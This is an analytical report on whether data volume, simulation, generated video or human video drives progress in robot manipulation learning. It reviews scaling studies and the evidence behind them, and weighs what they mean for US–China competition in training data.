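Doubling the number of places removes about 38 percent of the gap. The formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as the team had. The exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across both tasks, whether the team varied places, objects or both.

The score levelled off at 50 demonstrations per place, whether the data covered 8, 16 or 32 places. Lin and colleagues then tried this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the resulting models succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new places.

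This is a problem for the Chinese training grounds, where trainers may open the same microwave door hundreds of times. By Lin's numbers, most of those repetitions add very little unless the microwave or the room changes. Zhu Kai's estimate that a basic skill takes thousands of sets of data would be reasonable if the sets came from dozens of real workplaces, but collecting that many at one bench would be wasteful. However, Lin and colleagues studied only four fairly easy tasks and one type of model, and they expect delicate work to need more repetitions.

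Others have reached the same conclusion about variety. *Physical AI* calls it the most consistent finding in the field, and in Generalist's internal comparisons, quality and diversity also mattered more than volume. Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, gave an example at an industry panel, reported in 虎嗅's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026). A robot that travels 100 kilometres along an empty road at noon may teach the model almost nothing, but one that meets a plastic bag at a market junction in the morning rush may reveal that its camera and laser sensor give conflicting readings.

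### Computing power as a partial substitute

If data is what limits robots, extra computing power should eventually stop helping when the data stays the same. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), a team led from Meta, tested roughly this in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models ranging from 22 million to eight billion parameters on the same 6,692 hours of mostly public recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Each model predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given movement. To plan, the robot tries out many sequences of movements inside the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome looks most like a photograph of the finished task.

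Prediction error fell as computing power C increased, along a curve the team calls a second-order power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the floor. Because the exponent depends on C, the curve can bend in ways an ordinary power law cannot. The team fitted the curve to models of up to two billion parameters, then used it to predict the results of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. Its predictions were two to three times closer than an ordinary power law's. Most robot scaling studies never check a forecast this way.

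The largest models came close to the floor. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress probably requires more, and more varied, robot data, which supports An's view that physical data is the scarce input. But the floor also dropped when the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, so part of the apparent data shortage may be a weakness in technique.

Bigger models also need fewer demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) tested robots in a simulated benchmark after giving them five demonstrations per task. The robots succeeded 39.4 percent of the time with a two-billion-parameter model and 77.4 percent of the time with a 552-billion-parameter model. Additional demonstrations still helped on longer tasks. If this carries over to real robots, a country with more computing power can partly make up for having less data. That would favour the United States, which has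 far more computing capacity than China.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of the largest experiments measure prediction error rather than whether the robot completes its task. Prediction error doesn't capture how a robot's mistakes can compound as it moves. If its hand drifts a few millimetres, the next camera image differs from anything in the demonstrations, and the next prediction may be worse. Average error also doesn't show whether the model fails at critical moments, such as when the fingers close on a cup.

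Lin and colleagues scored their robots by hand because prediction error often did not track real performance. *Physical AI* cites an earlier experiment, robomimic, in which the version of a model with the lowest prediction error succeeded significantly less often in trials than the best version. Generalist also found that its own measures could disagree. Of the eight pretraining datasets it compared, the one with the highest prediction error on dexterous tasks was second-best on a measure that penalises movements no demonstrator would make.

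The link is closer in RoboJEPA, where models that predicted better generally planned better. But on a task that required reaching around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters at first beat one with a billion. The larger model did better only after the team trained the models to predict further ahead.

Counting hours also overstates how much information a dataset contains, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and so are many recordings of the same task in the same room. *Physical AI* lists three assumptions that scaling laws borrow from language modelling: that each unit of data is equally informative, that computing is the only cost, and that lower error means a better model. All three fit robot data poorly. Much of a robot dataset is like repeated text, and the gains from training a language model on the same text shrink rapidly after about four passes. In one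 simulated test, researchers ranked demonstrations by their effect on the robot's performance and matched the best existing results with less than a third of the data.

Some data has worse problems than repetition. Yao confirmed to 彭 (2026), in *机器人低质数据泛滥*, that a company had bought a million hours of data and found only 10 to 20 percent usable. Yao's firm, Maniformer, studied its more than 200,000 hours of robot recordings to find out why some of them fail. In one test, the robot had to pick up a block that started outside its camera's view. Operators who could see the block directly steered the arm straight to it, so the recordings didn't show why the arm moved that way. A model trained on them moved the arm correctly about half the time, close to chance. A model trained on recordings in which the operators saw only the camera's view and looked for the block first moved it correctly every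 time.

Precision creates a different problem. Experiments in *The Curse of Precision* (2026), all in simulation, covered three tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed this formula:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance, or how far off the robot may be, c is the finest tolerance the system can achieve, and m and n are constants. Suppose c is 1 millimetre and tightening the tolerance from 3 to 2 millimetres takes ten times as many demonstrations. Tightening it from 2 to 1.5 would then multiply the number by another hundred, and from 1.5 to 1.25 by another ten thousand. More data cannot take a robot past c, but a better sensor can lower c, as adding a wrist camera did, according to *Physical AI*. Better hardware may therefore be worth more than a larger archive for precise assembly work, which is central to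 much of An's case.

Companies also choose which results to publish. A developer whose robots stopped improving with more data would have little reason to announce it. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent, but the averages it publicises come from three that did. Xiaomi and Meta have made their models available, so outsiders can check them. Selective publication probably doesn't undermine the finding that more varied data helps, which academic work also supports, but it likely makes the reported rates of improvement too high.

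The strongest evidence for scaling comes from recordings that people made without a robot. Generalist, Xiaomi and Lin's team all varied the amount of this data, which any country can gather with handheld grippers. Their results are much weaker evidence of whether a large lead in teleoperation would help.

### What a lead is worth in time

Even if data scales well, a country that has more of it is ahead only by the time a rival needs to collect as much. Suppose one country has four times as much useful data as another, and both double their stocks every six months. Four times is two doublings, so the rival reaches the leader's present level in twelve months. By then the leader has moved on, and the rival is still twelve months behind. In general:

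lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

A fast-growing field could plausibly double its data every six months. Language models' training sets have doubled about that often since the early 2010s, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Generalist nearly doubled its own data in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1.

A leader loses its data advantage if a rival's stock keeps growing faster. If the leader starts with four times as much data and doubles its stock every six months, a rival that doubles its stock every four months gains one doubling on the leader each year. The rival therefore catches up in two years, when both have 64 times the rival's original stock.

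How much the remaining gap matters depends on the shape of the curve relating data to success. The table shows two countries that both double their data every six months, with the leader always having four times as much as the other. On the logarithmic curve, each doubling adds two percentage points to the success rate. On the power law, β is 0.3 and 2 percent of attempts fail regardless of how much data there is.

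| | Logarithmic: rival | Logarithmic: leader | Gap | Power law: rival | Power law: leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 75% | 79% | 4 points | 75.0% | 82.8% | 7.8 points |
| After 2 years | 83% | 87% | 4 points | 88.0% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| After 4 years | 91% | 95% | 4 points | 93.6% | 95.1% | 1.5 points |

If quality follows a logarithmic curve, the gap between the two countries stays the same as long as the curve holds and the ratio of their data doesn't change. If it follows a power law with a floor, the gap shrinks even while the leader keeps four times as much data, because both countries approach the same limit. The gap matters for longer if buyers care about the number of failures. After four years on the power law, the leader's robots still fail about a quarter less often than the rival's, which a factory that pays someone to fix every failure would notice. This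 difference also fades as both countries near the floor.

A twelve-month lead could still be valuable if robots must pass a threshold before customers will buy them. The first country whose robots passed it would win a year of orders, and its robots would spend that year at work.

The calculation also assumes that collection keeps growing exponentially. If each country instead collects a fixed number of hours a year, starting from nothing, and the leader collects four times as many, the lag grows. After one year the rival needs three more years to reach the leader's current stock, and after two years it needs six. An's argument that a head start becomes harder to replicate is strongest in this case, where the rival never speeds up. A centre with a fixed number of robots does produce data at a fairly steady rate, but robots and handheld grippers are easy to buy, and a rival three years behind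 has good reason to add more.

A country with more hours of data may not have more useful data. If a fifth of the leader's hours are usable and four-fifths of its rival's are, having four times as many hours gives the leader no more usable data than the rival.

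## Can simulation replace real-world data?

Simulation can already replace real robot data for picking up, carrying and placing rigid objects, at least in laboratory tests. In 2026, two teams trained robots without any real robot recordings and outperformed models trained on real recordings. An's claim that synthetic data can only multiply real recordings is therefore no longer true of these simple tasks. Cloth, liquids and precise assembly are harder because simulators model them poorly, but experiments on these harder tasks have so far needed so few real recordings that almost any country could collect them.

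### From a simulator to a real robot

A physics engine is a program that calculates, in tiny time steps, how virtual bodies move under gravity, motor forces and contact. A developer builds a virtual copy of the robot, places it in virtual rooms and runs thousands of these simulations at once. In reinforcement learning, the virtual robot tries movements and receives a reward for success. In imitation learning, a planning program or a person steers the robot through the task to produce demonstrations for the model to copy. The developer then loads the trained model onto a real robot. If it works without further training, researchers call the transfer "zero-shot".

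A model trained in only one virtual kitchen may depend on that kitchen's lighting or the exact weight of its cups. Developers therefore vary the lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and mass from run to run, a method called domain randomisation. This partly answers An's point that a simulator cannot reproduce friction nobody has measured, because developers don't need the exact value if the training range includes it.

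Contact is where simulators are least accurate. As Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain, real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a surface can stick one moment and slip the next. To run fast, simulators typically reduce contact to a few points or to springs. A robot can then learn a grip that holds only in the simulator, or exploit an error in the physics to score well. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the difference between a model's expected reward in simulation and in reality:

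gap = |J_sim − J_real|

The gap can be small even if the physics is wrong, as long as the model tolerates the errors.

Differences in appearance between simulation and the real world matter too. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid to fetch objects entirely in simulation, and it succeeded 73.3 percent of the time on real hardware. Replacing the model's image-processing component with another widely used one reduced success in simulation from 67 to 42 percent, and the real robot never completed the full task.

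### Why walking came first

*VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, reports that legged robots routinely learn to walk in simulation, while most robots that handle objects still learn from real recordings. Walking controllers tolerate inaccurate simulated physics well. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) compares two inaccurate physics engines, one that made the robot's movements oscillate and another that let its feet drift. The controllers still worked on a real four-legged robot.

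Walking probably transfers from simulation more easily than handling objects because it involves fewer unknowns. The most important thing to simulate is the robot's own body, which the developer can measure, and a robot can walk over ordinary ground without a camera. It can also correct a slightly misplaced foot with the next step. When a robot handles objects, each one may have a new shape, weight and surface, and a slightly wrong grip can end the attempt. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a survey from January 2025, found only a few cases in which skills combining walking and handling had transferred from simulation, because learned controllers struggled to make stable contact or apply precise forces.

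Xue and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. The real robot succeeded in 54 of 59 attempts. A person with over 1,000 hours of practice at steering the robot succeeded every time but was slightly slower, and a novice succeeded 73 percent of the time. Training still relied on 200 demonstrations that people gave in the simulator. Success in simulation was nearly 95 percent with them and below 10 percent without them.

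### Training without real robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is the broadest test so far. The team trained a model on 1.7 million simulated trajectories (recordings of complete attempts), which scripted planners produced in a collection of more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes. The model then moved real objects to real places in four settings it had never seen, succeeding in 79.2 percent of 120 trials. π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 percent.

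Better design explains part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the data, the team also trained a copy of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated trajectories alone. The copy succeeded 46.5 percent of the time, well ahead of the original π0. Door opening went much worse, with only two of nine attempts succeeding, though hardware faults interfered.

*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA and University of Texas project from November, addresses the need for varied objects in simulation. Coding agents search the web for pictures of mugs, for example, and write a program that generates mugs of different heights, widths and handle shapes. Other agents check that the program covers the common shapes and that each mug is physically plausible. A person steers a virtual robot through the task once. The agents adapt that demonstration to each new mug, and software creates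 more demonstrations by moving the objects around, keeping only the runs that succeed.

With 10 object models and 1,000 trajectories per task, the real robots scored 57.6 percent on average. With 160 models and 16,000 trajectories, they scored above 96 percent on each of three tasks: placing a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a stand and putting a charger in a drawer. The whole project included more than 5,000 real trials.

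The error fell from 42.4 percent to under 4 percent as the data grew sixteenfold. If it followed a power law, the exponent was at least 0.85, slightly larger than any that Lin and colleagues measured with real demonstrations. Two points are too few to establish a power law, and the largest models also trained for longer. Still, the result suggests that well-made simulated data can improve a robot about as fast as real data does. At this scale, a person contributed one demonstration per task.

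At a smaller scale, Dai and colleagues also used simulation to beat models trained on 60 real demonstrations per task, by 30 percent on average. Sixty is too few to show much about how simulation would compare with thousands of real recordings.

The team still had to measure its robot. It weighed the parts of the arms, because some of the manufacturer's figures were inaccurate, and ran one arm through a 12-second test movement to tune the virtual motors. The human demonstration also mattered. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write programs for the tasks, the programs succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in simulation, but models trained on them almost always failed on real robots. The programs paused, changed speed and often handled objects that the wrist camera could not see, which resembles the fault that Maniformer found in some of its human operators' recordings.

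### Mixing simulated and real data

Many developers combine the two kinds of data. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual formula:

training error = α × (error on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (error on real data)

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a robot that picked up and placed a cup did best when 99 percent of the examples sampled in training came from the simulator, and did worse with an even split. Raising the simulator's share to between 99.5 and 99.9 percent cut success from 95 to as low as 60 percent, so even a tiny share of real data was valuable on this task. Simulation also helps developers who have plenty of real data. *R²D²*, an NVIDIA research digest, reports that adding simulation raised success by 38 percent on average even with 400 real demonstrations.

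The clearest counterexample comes from China. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid on three tasks, including squatting to pick up a hat and carrying it to a cabinet, and tested each mixture 60 times on the real robot.

| Training data per task | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 46.7% |
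| 100 real and 800 simulated | 53.3% |

The simulated demonstrations were about as good as the same number of real ones. Adding real data to the 800 simulated demonstrations seemed to hurt performance, although the 13-point difference over 60 trials could be chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model struggled because simulated and real images look different. In a small follow-up, they kept the simulated movements but replaced the simulated images with real ones, and the model trained on the mixed data then succeeded in all ten trials.

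Recording 50 successful demonstrations took 1.8 times as long, on average, as generating them in simulation, but rebuilding the scenes and objects beforehand took more than seven hours. By these figures, simulation saves time overall only after about 650 demonstrations across the three tasks. However, most of the time simulation takes is computer time. In tests with new positions and objects, the robot succeeded 69 percent of the time after training with the simulation pipeline, compared with 23 percent after training on the 100 real demonstrations.

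### Generated data

Simulators need someone, or some agent, to build the objects and their physics. Video models can produce realistic footage without that work, but footage contains no actions. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, an NVIDIA project, solved this in four steps:

1. They took a video model that had learned from internet footage and trained it further on recordings of a particular robot, so that it learned how that robot looks and moves.
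2. They gave the model a photograph of a scene and an instruction, and it produced a clip of the robot carrying out the instruction.
3. A second model estimated the robot's movements from the changes between frames. It had learned to do so from real recordings, which contain both.
4. They paired the clips with the estimated movements and trained the robot's controller on them.

DreamGen started with 2,884 recordings of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down, and generated 50 video clips for each of 14 new behaviours, such as ironing a shirt or watering flowers. Training on the clips raised success on those behaviours from 11.2 to 43.2 percent. In rooms the robot had never seen, success rose from zero to 28.5 percent. These rates are far too low for paid work, but the training data included no real recordings of the new behaviours.

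Generated clips also helped with tasks that are hard to simulate, including folding towels, wiping up liquids and scooping sweets. Most of these experiments used only 10 to 13 real recordings per task. The average success rate rose from 37 to 46.4 percent on a humanoid, from 23 to 37 percent on one robot arm and from 21 to 45.5 percent on another. NVIDIA says it used the method to produce training data for its GR00T N1.5 model in 36 hours, instead of nearly three months of manual collection.

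*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, identifies the main danger of generated video as clips that look right but show something a robot cannot do. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to DreamGen led from Peking University, uses a simulator to filter out such clips. The team builds a virtual copy of the scene from a photograph of it and one to four of the objects, then trains the video model on simulated runs. They replay every generated movement in the simulator and keep only those that complete the task.

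Across seven real tasks, a π0.5 model adapted with 50 generated trajectories per task succeeded 55 percent of the time on average. It reached 64 percent with 50 real demonstrations and only 9 percent with raw simulation data. Five real demonstrations plus 50 generated trajectories reached 66 percent, so the generated trajectories made up for the other 45 real demonstrations. When half the generated trajectories had failed the replay, success fell to 24 percent.

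Other 2026 results vary widely. In *BWM* (2026), a model trained on data generated by a video model succeeded 94.5 percent of the time on two benchmark tasks, compared with 71.5 percent when trained on real data. Data from six other video models gave success rates between 14 and 58 percent. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), a model did better on all four real-world tasks when it trained on about 800 hours of generated data before its real data, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the data's quality from that of the additional training.

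### How large must the seed be?

The experiments show how small the seed, the material that synthetic data starts from, can be.

| Project | Starting material | Data produced | Real-world success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoB0T | Virtual objects and scripted planners | 1.7 million trajectories | 79.2% |
| SimScale | One demonstration per task, in simulation | 16,000 trajectories per task | Above 96% |
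| Zero-HLM | 15 demonstrations per task, in simulation | 800 trajectories per task in the main test | 66.7% |
| Grounded-Dreamer | Two to five photographs | 50 trajectories per task | 55% |
| DreamGen | 2,884 real recordings of picking and placing | 50 clips per new behaviour | 43.2% |

Some of these projects relied on more real data than the table suggests. Grounded-Dreamer's best results came from π0.5, which was pretrained on thousands of hours of real recordings. With a smaller model that lacked this pretraining, success fell to 43 percent. Zero-HLM adapted a version of NVIDIA's GR00T, a family of models trained partly on data from real robots. SimScale and MolmoB0T provide cleaner evidence against An, because their main models were pretrained on images, and in MolmoB0T's case also on language and video, but not on robot data.

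Even where real seed data is necessary, the amount has been small enough to collect without a national network of training grounds. One worker at An's rate of just under 200 demonstrations a day could record DreamGen's 2,884 demonstrations in about three weeks. At the same rate, a team of 20 could record ten demonstrations for each of 10,000 tasks in a little over a month.

The variety of the seed data matters more than the amount. *WoVR+* (2026) trained a world model on 500 recorded runs and used it to generate more. The extra data raised success from 71 to 91 percent when every attempt began from the same positions, but only from 72.7 to 76.6 percent when the positions varied. Jiang and colleagues found that gains on two tasks levelled off at about 150 generated trajectories, whereas SimScale kept improving up to 16,000 as it added new object shapes.

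Developers may also have to keep adding new real-world data to the initial seed set. In *WorldSample* (2026), new recordings from the real robot continually update the world model, which then generates better training data. The MolmoB0T team expects reliable deployment to require data from the robot's actual workplace, including its failures. A continuing need for such data would favour whoever has robots at work, which is a different advantage from having a large archive of staged recordings.

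### The tasks that still resist

Cloth and liquids are hard to simulate because their shape changes continuously, and the MolmoB0T team left out soft objects and contact-heavy work for this reason. Generated video doesn't need a physics simulator, but DreamGen's gains on towels and spills are modest. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), a bean-pouring robot did better with enough generated data than with real data alone, though the test had only 20 trials per setting.

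Precise insertion remains the strongest argument for real data, because success can depend on forces that a camera does not capture. Researchers have transferred some assembly skills from simulation, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, but in SimScale's charger task the robot puts the charger in a drawer rather than plugging it into a socket. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one of the models tested failed every attempt at two contact-heavy tasks, whatever the mix of real and simulated data. Adding simulated data raised another model's success rate on one of those tasks from 50 to 70 percent, which suggests that the choice of model was part of the problem.

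Generated data is starting to replace some real touch data as well. The world model in *DexTouch-WM* (2026) generates touch readings along with video. One controller scored 0.694 when half its training data was generated, compared with 0.731 when all of it was real. But the system first had to learn touch from real sensors, and the benefit of generated data varied by controller and task.

### Who gains if simulation is enough

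If simulation suffices, computing power and software matter more than cheap labour. DreamGen's largest dataset, 240,000 samples, took 54 hours to generate on 1,500 NVIDIA chips, or about 20 chip-minutes per sample. A worker at An's rate would need at least 1,200 days to record that many. Jiang and colleagues say that computing power limited the size of their experiments, and Xue and colleagues needed up to 64 chips before training became reliable. The need for computing power favours the United States, although much depends on whether China can obtain advanced chips.

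The advantage is smaller for narrow tasks. Yang and colleagues generated their data on eight RTX 4090 gaming cards, and the Allen Institute has publicly released its models, data and code. The two countries also rely on each other's products. Zero-HLM and Grounded-Dreamer, both from Chinese teams, used NVIDIA's simulation software, and NVIDIA researchers tested VIRAL on a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

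China's training grounds have the most to lose from simulation, because much of their work is teaching robots to move boxes, and simulation works best for moving rigid objects. Their recordings would be harder to replace if more of them showed robots handling cloth, fitting parts together or using touch sensors.

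## Can video of people replace data from robots?

Video of people can already replace most of the robot data used for pretraining. One team trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, and the copy trained on human video made better predictions on tasks it had not been trained on. Human video also shows tasks that simulators handle badly, such as folding cloth and pouring liquids. But nearly every successful method still adds some robot data, from a few hours to nearly 15,000, and video does not record force or touch.

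Video of people is also real-world data. If it works well enough for training robots, a large stock of robot recordings loses much of its value, and the advantage passes to whoever can film people doing the widest variety of work.

### Recovering the missing actions

Film contains no motor commands, so researchers estimate the actions, replace them with a code, or train the model to predict the film itself.

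To estimate the actions, software works out how the head-mounted camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand in every frame. Together these give the wrist's path through the room, without the movements of the wearer's head. *EgoScale* describes the arm's action as the change in the wrist since the start of a short sequence:

ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹ × W(t)

W(t) is a matrix that holds the wrist's position and orientation at time t. A robot arm can make the same change even if its joints are unlike a person's. For the fingers, a program searches for the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match the person's pose and that the hand can physically reach. For a robot with simple grippers, *Open-HumanWAM* needs only the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

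gripper opening = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

*SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a short code called a latent action. One network compares two frames from the same clip and compresses the difference into this code. Another receives the earlier frame and the code, and must reconstruct the main visual features of the later frame. The code is too small to hold the whole picture, so it mostly records what changed. A robot model can then learn to predict these codes from both video of people and robot recordings.

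Such codes tend to group clips by their surroundings instead of by the movement. Jin and colleagues corrected this by using short written descriptions of the clips to move the code for a person grasping a cup, for example, closer to the codes for robots grasping things. The robot codes also had to reproduce real motor commands, so they kept the information needed for control. In a simulated test that used video of another type of robot in place of video of people, the correction raised success in varied scenes from 36.8 to 48.6 percent.

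A world-action model predicts both actions and the next frames of a video. Predicting frames requires no labels, so the model can learn even from video in which software cannot track the hands. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports gains on a simulated benchmark after pretraining on 15,000 hours of video with no action labels. But labels still help a lot. In one *Open-HumanWAM* experiment, a model trained on 1,000 hours of unlabelled video succeeded in 13.0 percent of attempts against unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 34.8 percent when half of the video had hand movements labelled.

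### Five thousand hours of each

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. The team pretrained one version of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several types of robot. Software estimated the hand movements in the video, so both datasets described actions in the same form. The team then post-trained each version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

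The researchers measured how far each model's predicted actions were from the real ones in robot recordings the model had not seen. Some recordings showed the 15 practised tasks with new objects, and others showed 25 tasks that were not in post-training. They then ran two of the models on a real two-armed robot, which placed cups, sorted fruit and vegetables, and stamped paper.

| Pretraining | Error, practised tasks | Error, new tasks | Real success, familiar objects | Real success, new objects |
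|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.0103 | About 0.0268 | 40% | 0% |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 | 92.5% | 90% |

Pretraining on human video and on robot data gave nearly equal results on practised tasks. On new tasks, the error was about 20 percent lower with human video than with robot data. The error with human video kept falling as the amount of video rose from 100 to 5,000 hours, while the error with robot data stayed near 0.025 regardless of the hours used. After pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot data, the model did only about 5 percent better on new tasks than with no pretraining.

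The paper's abstract gives larger figures for pretraining on human video: 24 percent lower error, and success rates 52.5 and 90 percent higher. All three are comparisons with no pretraining, not with robot data. The increases in success rate are in percentage points, from 40 to 92.5 percent and from 0 to 90 percent.

### Was the robot data a fair rival?

Ma and colleagues chose the human clips for variety but assembled the robot set from existing datasets, which mostly show scripted tasks in a limited number of laboratories. Human video also contains more examples per hour. Their 100 hours of human video held about 45,000 separate movements, while their 100 hours of robot data held about 8,000 because teleoperated arms move slowly and often stand idle. This is an advantage of video, since collectors pay by the hour, but it means the two models were not trained on the same number of examples.

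The team also kept the tasks in the robot pretraining set separate from the test tasks. They do not describe doing this for the human video, which may have shown people doing similar tasks. They never ran the robot-pretrained version on a real robot, so they compared the two kinds of data only by prediction error, which can be a poor guide to performance.

The same group's *Open-HumanWAM* partly fills this gap by counting completed tasks in a simulator. With 100 hours of pretraining data, robot data gave slightly better results in unfamiliar conditions. With 5,000 hours, models pretrained on human video completed 52.3 percent of tasks against new backgrounds, compared with 45.6 percent for those pretrained on robot data. When the lighting, clutter and table height changed too, the rates were 27.6 and 22.4 percent. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot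 data.

Human video has therefore beaten existing robot data, but neither experiment tested whether it would beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings from a thousand different homes. DROID covers 564 scenes but has only 350 hours of recordings. That untested possibility does little to support the case for China's training grounds, because they record staged work at fixed stations, which is the kind of robot data that human video beat.

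### Do the gains continue?

*EgoScale* measured how the error in predicting people's hand movements fell as the amount of video D increased:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The formula fits all five measurements almost perfectly, from 1,000 to about 20,000 hours of video. The paper defines D in hours, but the formula predicts a positive error at this scale only if D is in thousands of hours. After post-training on the same demonstrations, the robots' average task-completion score also rose, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

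With these rounded constants, the error would reach zero at about three million hours of video, so the gains must shrink before that point. JD.com plans to film more than three times that much.

Other teams also found steady gains within the range they tested. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), results on four real-robot tasks improved with each increase in human video, up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed the same. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success against new backgrounds rose from 49.1 percent with 100 hours of human video to 73.2 percent with 50,000, but success in the scenes where the robot had practised stayed between 87 and 89 percent. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and the lighting in tests on a physical robot, the model trained with 50,000 hours of video succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts, compared with 2.5 percent for the model trained without any.

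These results also suggest that a better model can make up for having less video. The group improved its model partway through the project, partly by having it generate a short video of what should happen before it chose its actions. The improved model reached 49.1 percent against new backgrounds after 100 hours of human video, while the original needed 1,000 hours to reach 48.2 percent. A rival with a tenth of the video could have matched the leader by using a better design, at least until the leader copied it.

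Variety mattered here as well. Success rose faster when the extra hours included new tasks and scenes than when they covered the same ones.

### Robots first or people first?

Physical Intelligence started with robot data and added video of people later. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues mixed 14 hours of human video into the post-training of the company's π0.5 model. The video showed things missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar home or eggs sorted by colour.

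Adding human video to the training data raised success at tidying a spice rack in the new home from 32 to 71 percent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 percent. The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons but not being sorted, so the model trained without human video placed them more or less at random and got 57 percent right. The model trained with human video got 78 percent right.

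The gains depended on the model's pretraining. Models with no robot pretraining, or pretrained on a quarter of the full variety of robot scenes and tasks, gained nothing from the video. Those pretrained on three-quarters or more gained a lot, and the model that had also trained on other types of robot gained the most. This is the main evidence for Levine's view that a model needs training on robot data before it can make good use of video.

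NVIDIA's *EgoScale* seems to contradict Kareer and colleagues' result, since its model learned from video of people first, but the two projects used the video differently. Kareer and colleagues used a few hours to teach particular new skills. *EgoScale* used 20,000 hours to teach general handling, then adapted the model to a robot with matched recordings of people and robots doing similar tasks. A small amount of video probably helps only a model already trained on robot data, whereas a very large amount can be used before the robot data.

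If robot data did have to come first, a country would need enough varied robot data to pass a threshold. Physical Intelligence passed it alone, with a little over 10,000 hours of real-world data. Several companies in either country could do the same, so the threshold would delay a latecomer but not give the leader a lasting advantage.

### How much robot data is still necessary?

| Project | Human video | General robot data | Robot data for each task |
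|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | None | 100 demonstrations |
| *EgoScale* | 20,854 hours | 4 hours | 20 to 100 demonstrations |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, human pretraining only | 50,000 hours | None | 50 demonstrations |
| Jin and colleagues | 2,678 hours | 888 hours | 2 to 9 hours |
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | More than 10,000 hours | Recordings of similar tasks |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, mixed pretraining | 45,938 hours | 14,618 hours | None |

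The four hours of teleoperation in Fan's recipe do not include the demonstrations for each task, but at An's rate one worker could record 100 of them in just over half a day.

Human video also reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and five demonstrations per task performed better with new backgrounds than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no video. *EgoScale* used a single robot demonstration plus 100 recordings of people doing the same task. The robot scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps. It failed without both the large video set and the matched recordings.

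Video of people doing the exact task can also replace additional robot demonstrations. Jin and colleagues kept the teleoperated robot recordings of four tasks fixed and added more human video of the same tasks. The average success rate over 80 trials rose from 53.75 percent with a tenth of the video to 72.5 percent with all of it.

Robots that must attempt a new task with no practice need far more robot data. In the mixed version of *Open-HumanWAM*, the robot receives an instruction and a picture of the finished result. With 14,618 hours of robot data, it succeeded in 20.0 percent of attempts at 20 real tasks. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised the success rate to 30.5 percent, a clear gain, but the rate is still far too low for paid work.

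In simulation, robot data raised success more than video did. Increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success from 2.8 to 11.5 percent, and adding 45,938 hours of video then raised it by another 2.5 points. When robot data made up half of each training batch, success on the ten harder real tasks rose from 19 to 27 percent, but on the ten easier ones it fell from 42 to 31 percent. With 100 attempts in each group, some of that difference may be luck.

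Developers who want a robot that can try any task as soon as it arrives therefore still have a reason to run training grounds. Even so, the Cixi centre alone could record 14,618 hours of data in about six months at full capacity.

### What a camera misses

Every version of the mixed model failed all ten of its attempts to plug a cable into a power strip. The task needs precise alignment and then the right amount of force, and video shows force poorly. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether its grip is safe or about to crack the shell. Kareer and colleagues did not estimate from the video how far people's hands were open, so the model learned its grip from robot data alone.

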